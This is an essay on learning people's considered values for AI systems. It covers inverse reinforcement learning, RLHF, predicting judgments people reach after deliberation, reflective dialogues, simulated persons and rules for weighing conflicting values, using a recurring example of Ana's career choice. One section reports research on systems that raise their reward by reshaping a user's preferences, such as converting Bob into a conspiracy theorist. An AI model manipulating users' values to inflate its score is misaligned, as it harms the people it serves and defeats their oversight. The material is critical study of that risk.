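Most value learning leaves out the deliberation. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches what someone does and looks for a reward function (a rule that scores actions and outcomes) that would explain it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots, people say which of two outputs they prefer and the system learns a reward function from their answers. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), both methods usually assume that people are roughly rational. The probability of choosing an option $c$ is

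$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(c)),$$

where $U(c)$ is the option's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

Suppose a system asks Ana on many days which of her four options she would choose. She says she would stay on the half of those days when she has been thinking about money, and retrain on the other half, when she has been thinking about meaning. The model that best fits these answers gives staying and retraining the same utility and puts part-time far below both, although Ana ranks part-time second every time. It also treats her conflict between money and meaning as a tie, so one extra day of holiday in her present job would make the system recommend staying.

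Choices also fit many different sets of values. In an example from de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), Ben takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. A system that knows he hates anchovies can infer a mistake, but it needs some way to learn this first. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even a system that favours simple explanations cannot rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

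Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A system that assumed this would give more weight to decisions people made after longer thought. This would bring the system closer to people's considered preferences, but time spent thinking is a poor substitute for hearing counterarguments. Ana, for example, could think about her job for years without learning that the salary table was out of date.

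### Predicting what people think after more thought

Recording long deliberation takes a lot of time. In an early attempt to get round this, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues trained algorithms on many quick judgments and fewer slow ones (*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, 2018). More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments, either on estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, or on whether statements by American politicians and journalists were true.

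For the estimates, people gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another 60 seconds to change it, then another 180. For the political statements, they had 30, 90 and 360 seconds and could search the web. The researchers hid some of the slow answers and had the algorithms predict them. One of the two best algorithms had a mean squared error of 0.098 on the estimates. When it could learn from only about 3% of the slow answers, its error rose to 0.114, still below the 0.138 from always answering 50%. On the political statements, its errors in the same two conditions were 0.123 and 0.127, compared with 0.137 for always answering 50%.

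We can learn little about any individual from these results, because that algorithm pooled everyone's answers and ignored who had given them. Slow answers also differed less from fast ones than Evans and colleagues had hoped, and they concluded that their dataset had serious limitations. The questions also had correct answers, so the algorithms were not learning values. In a third task, which was closer to Ana's case, researchers judged how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

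Ought, a research organisation and partner in the project, saw the work as related to training fast systems to imitate careful human judgment, as Christiano's predictor would. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* lists the app that collected the data as discontinued. Language models can now use a question's wording far better than the 2018 algorithms could, but they would still require records of what particular people thought before and after deliberating.

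Even good records would not show what Ana would have said if she had heard a different argument first. Armstrong proposes that a system estimate this using "one-step hypotheticals", which are short imagined events, such as a friend's question or an email, that get the person to consider something and judge it. The system estimates how she would react to each of a vast number of such events over, say, a week, assuming each is the first of its kind that week. Armstrong keeps the events short so that the system learns about her values without changing them much. He expects her answers to conflict when the wording or timing differs, and thinks the pattern of conflicts is also informative.

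This addresses one difficulty in Cailloux's framework, that nobody can unhear an argument. In the hypotheticals, both the argument from pay and the argument from meaning can be the first one Ana hears. But whether an argument is decisive in Cailloux's sense also depends on what she hears before and after it, which a single step cannot fully test. So one-step hypotheticals could show that an argument is not decisive, but not that it is. The estimates are also hard to check, because only one event can really come first for each person.

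A reader asked Armstrong whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to invent answers that they later defend. He thought they would do a bit of both.

### Dialogues that prompt reflection

A system could instead help a person deliberate and learn from the conversation. Blair, Larson and Law (*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) tested this with 21 people, who each taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. The setting was a small grid of four orchards containing apples and rubbish. Each orchard belonged to one of four simulated agents, and the participants judged one agent's behaviour.

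The system first shows a person several clips of the agent behaving in very different ways, and she explains whether each is respectful. A language model then guesses which features matter to her and suggests others. In an example from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier account of the system, the model guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and asks whether she also wants to consider stealing apples or picking up rubbish. If this changes her mind, she can explain the clips again. The system then asks about the clip it is least sure how to classify. After that, the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

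A second study, with nine people, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each method matched the person's own judgment. (For respect, the figures are averaged so that guessing would score 50.)

| Method | Respect | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68 | 65 |
| Language model without it | 59 | 53 |
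| Simple neural network trained on 30 of the person's labels | 59 | 79 |
| Simple neural network trained on everyone's labels | 48 | 77 |

The reflective system was given only four labelled clips per person in the first study and six dilemmas in the second. It did best where people disagreed most about the value, but an ordinary neural network with more labels did much better on the car dilemmas. The system used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the method would probably do better today.

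A harder problem is that the system may have changed the definitions it was meant to learn. According to the interviews, at least five of the 21 participants reconsidered their idea of respect after seeing the system's suggestions. Everyone labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so the scores measure agreement with the definitions people held by then. Without labels from before the dialogue, the researchers could not distinguish learning a person's definition from changing it. The dialogue also did not test the new definition against objections, so a person could confirm it as stable without hearing the best argument against it.

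*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes a similar agent for major life decisions, which would suit Ana better. The agent tracks which kinds of thoughts a person dwells on and asks about the ones she may have overlooked. For example, if she has analysed only salary and costs, it might ask about distance from family. If she says she left something out on purpose, the agent accepts this, so she has some control over which considerations count.

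### Simulating the person

A language model could also stand in for Ana and process far more arguments than she has time for. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) takes a small step in this direction by predicting which of two chatbot responses a particular person would prefer. The model uses examples of that person's earlier judgments, their reasons, and data on how they used the interface. It first predicts whether they have a preference, then which response they prefer. Allowing "no preference" improves on forcing a choice, but it does not distinguish options the person values equally from options they cannot compare.

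*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) proposes testing such simulations by whether they match what the person would actually say or do. It reports that language models often stereotype the people they imitate, and warns that people who help design their own simulation may trust it too much. The test is even harder for a considered set, because the simulation has to match what Ana would say after hearing arguments that nobody has put to her.

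Simulated people may also be too stubborn. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) reports that agents with assigned personalities rarely gave up their first position in simulated group discussions. In one experiment, they chose between saving 200 lives for certain and taking a one-third chance of saving all 600, and discussion mostly strengthened their initial leanings. In other experiments, the agents acknowledged each other's arguments without changing their minds. If a simulated Ana behaved like this, the system would mistake her shallow preference for her considered one.

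Researchers could check for this by giving simulated participants the Allais choices and then the arguments. Many people switched in the experiment with real money, so a simulation whose participants rarely switched would be unsuitable for estimating a considered set, however well it predicted people's first answers.

### Choosing when several options survive

Suppose the system has learned Ana's two arguments correctly and knows how strongly each favours every option. If part-time gets the higher of the two scores considered earlier, the possible rules give these results:

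| | Stay | Part-time | Sabbatical | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for pay | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Score for meaning | 0 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Average, equal weights | 5 | **6** | 3 | 5 |
| Average, 70% weight on pay | **7** | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Lowest score | 0 | **6** | 3 | 0 |

With a weight of $w$ on pay, staying scores $10w$, retraining scores $10(1-w)$ and part-time always scores 6. Part-time is best when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, staying above that range, and retraining below it. The considered set does not help choose $w$, because it records which options survive, not how much each argument matters.

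The definition of the set also affects which option a system can choose by averaging. A system that first narrowed the options to the single-argument set would have excluded part-time, the best option under equal weights, while the pairwise set would have kept it.

Another weakness of averaging is that equal weights mean nothing until someone has fixed the scales. If the system doubled all the scores for pay, staying would average 10 and part-time 9, and the recommendation would change even though nothing about Ana was different.

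Armstrong proposes combining a person's conflicting preferences through a form of averaging. The system weights each value by how strongly the person holds it. It also estimates how far each value counts for or against particular rewards and other values. If Ana wishes she cared less about money, that wish would reduce her weight on pay, but not below zero, because she does not want to be poor.

A person may not have formed some of her values yet. Armstrong gives the example of someone with no opinion about liposuction. She might oppose it after hearing that lazy people use it to cheat, but approve after hearing that efficient people use it to optimise. Armstrong would average the weights she might later give the matter, counting only futures in which the system has not unduly influenced her. He regards defining those futures as a critical unsolved problem.

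Averaging over futures can also give an answer that suits none of the person's possible future selves. Suppose Ana is equally likely to end up putting 90% of the weight on pay or 90% on meaning. The average is equal weights, so the system picks part-time, with a score of 6. But one future Ana would give staying a 9, and the other would give retraining a 9. The system should delay the decision if it can wait.

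**Worst-case choice** picks the option whose lowest score is highest, which is again part-time. It needs no weights, but it still needs comparable scales. It can also be too cautious. For example, it would reject a job that scored 10 for pay and 5.9 for meaning, because part-time scores at least 6 on both.

**Acting only on unanimity** means changing Ana's situation only if the change is better on at least one argument and worse on none. While she is in her present job, the system does nothing, because every alternative pays less. If she were on a sabbatical, it would move her to part-time work, which is better on both arguments. The rule needs no weights or comparable scales, but the result depends on where she starts.

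**Asking** gives the decision back to Ana. If every value of $w$ is equally likely, the system's best guess without asking is part-time, with an expected score of 6. If she can state her weight accurately, the expected score rises to

$$\int_0^1 \max\bigl(10w,\; 6,\; 10(1-w)\bigr)\,dw = 7.6.$$

The answer is worth 1.6 points, so the system should ask unless the time and trouble of answering would outweigh that gain for Ana. But the calculation works only if she already has a weight to report. If she has never thought about it, she may make up a number that depends on how the question is worded. It might be better to ask whether she could stand by each of the remaining options after seeing the arguments for and against it.

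### When the system changes what it measures

A system that can influence Ana can also raise its score by changing what she values. At equal weights, her best option scores 6. If the system persuades her that only pay matters, she stays in her job, which scores 10 by her new standard. Retraining also scores 10 if it persuades her that only meaning matters. A system that maximises her later satisfaction gains four points either way, and would use whichever persuasion was easier.

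*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of this problem. A person's state of mind $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, determines the reward function $R_\theta$ they use to judge the system's actions. These actions can change $\theta$ as well as the rest of the world.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rate the first theory at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at 100. The total of his ratings is positive by the third step, so a system that maximises this total and plans at least three steps ahead always converts him. Planning only one step ahead would protect Bob, but it does not work in general because some content, such as clickbait, gets a good rating immediately and does its damage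 later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious. These are five of them:

| Whose judgment counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment, as in many recommender systems | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her final judgment, as in standard RLHF | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
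| Her initial judgment | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| The judgments she would have had without the system | The system cannot help her improve on them |
| One privileged standard, such as extrapolated volition | Someone has to choose the standard |

Even following a person's initial judgment does not prevent a system from influencing them. Carroll and colleagues borrow the example of Derek from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his initial judgment pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Ana could be in the same position if she retrained and then came to value security.

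Carroll and colleagues propose a condition they call unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ meets it if every reward function the person might come to have rates that policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

This is the unanimity rule again, with possible states of mind in place of arguments and inaction as the starting point. It allows influence that all of Bob's possible selves would welcome, but they disagree, so only inaction qualifies. The rule is also vulnerable because it includes states of mind that only manipulation could produce. If a persuasive speaker could make Ana distrust all statistics, that version of her might object when the system corrects the salary table, and that objection alone would block the correction. The rule therefore needs an exclusion condition on states of mind, as the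 definitions of the considered set do.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that the rule would often recommend inaction, since inaction always satisfies it. The objection is slightly unfair, because Carroll and colleagues also require that no other policy be better by some reward functions and worse by none. If Ana were on a sabbatical, and pay and meaning were the only standards she might come to have, this requirement would rule out leaving her on it. But the objection holds whenever her possible selves disagree about every change, which is likely for important decisions.

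Kanwal and Tran think AI systems cannot avoid influencing people's preferences, so designers should regulate the influence. They treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants through goals and identity to lasting values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- It does not create too much conflict between the layers.
- The person does not regret the outcome too much when she looks back.
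- It changes her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed.
- It does not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

The second constraint has the same weakness as judging by final approval, because the system may have shaped the person who looks back. The third is meant to limit this influence by capping the total difference, added up over time, between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy. The cap limits good arguments as well as manipulation. If one conversation about the salary table made Ana switch from staying to retraining, the change might exceed the cap even though she had only learned a fact.

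Kanwal and Tran leave open how large the limits should be and which baseline to use. They also accept that comparing with no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Someone applying the framework to Ana would first have to choose the limits and the baseline, and these choices resemble deciding which arguments and states of mind to exclude.

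A simpler precaution is to ask more than once. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) recommends asking people for their judgment at the time and again after the consequences appear, because people revise and sometimes rebuild their preferences when they see the results. The system could ask Ana when she decides and again after six months on a ward. Her second answer would draw on experience that no argument could have given her. But she would be answering as a nurse, and the system could not compare her answer with the one she would have given if she had stayed in her job.

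### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the approach should not start from preferences, because people construct them from their values and reasons. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, combines the evaluations where she can, and then decides. Ana's scores for pay and meaning belong to the first stage, and a weight on pay would belong to the second. Using a single reward function assumes that the second stage always succeeds. In their example, a person choosing between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom may find the two incomparable.

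They accept reward learning for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost. For a general assistant, they think aiming at better-informed preferences is only a partial solution. It works when someone has learned a fact or reasoned further, but not when her values have changed without her becoming better informed. They would have the assistant follow a standard of what a good assistant does that the people affected have agreed on.

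*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) adds that preferences mix values with everything else that affects choice. Someone who puts career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether the cause is ambition or social pressure. Like other critics of idealised preferences, Edelman and colleagues hold that filtering out the pressure requires a view about what is good for people, which preferences cannot provide. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent why people care about things and distinguish values from addictions and fads. For example, an assistant might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life.

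A considered set partly answers this criticism if the system keeps the arguments along with the options. The system can then record that Ana favours staying because of pay, and detect when a counterargument defeats that reason. A list of the surviving options alone would lose this information. The point about filtering still applies, since somebody has to decide whether the travel agent's story counts as an argument. But thick models raise the same question when they separate a value from a fad. Edelman and colleagues describe these models as "still mostly theoretical". Kanwal and Tran similarly complain that the proposal lacks mechanisms for training or controlling a system.

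De Font-Reaulx offers a different defence of value learning, against the worry that human values are too complicated to infer from the few choices a system can observe. People want many things because they lead to other things. Nobody needs to watch a stranger meet a scorpion to know that he would not want one in his bedroom. If $r(o)$ is the value of an outcome $o$ for its own sake, its total value in de Font-Reaulx's simplified formula can be written as

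$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_x \bigl[V(x) - V(\neg x)\bigr]\bigl[P(x \mid o) - P(x \mid \neg o)\bigr],$$

where each $x$ is a further outcome that $o$ makes more or less likely. Suppose keeping her flat is worth 20 points more to Ana than losing it, and a new job would raise her chance of keeping it from 60% to 90%. The job then gains 6 points, even if she has never considered it.

This would help a system score new options, and it represents some of the reasons ordinary preference data leave out. It does not answer Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' point about values that people cannot compare, because it puts every outcome on one scale. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open whether a system should help someone get what he actually wants or what he would want with accurate beliefs. For example, a man may want to smoke only because he thinks it is nearly harmless.

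*Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about how an AI system should behave, but not as the final standard, since people can want things that are prejudiced or self-defeating. It suggests that language models could help people carry out something like wide reflective equilibrium, but warns that the models could also push everyone towards the same conclusions.

On this view, Ana's considered set would be part of what an assistant needs to know, and a separate standard would determine how the assistant uses it. If both staying and retraining remained in the set, a good assistant would probably explain the case for each and let her choose. People who agree on that may still disagree about harder cases, such as whether the assistant should raise a strong argument that Ana has asked not to hear.
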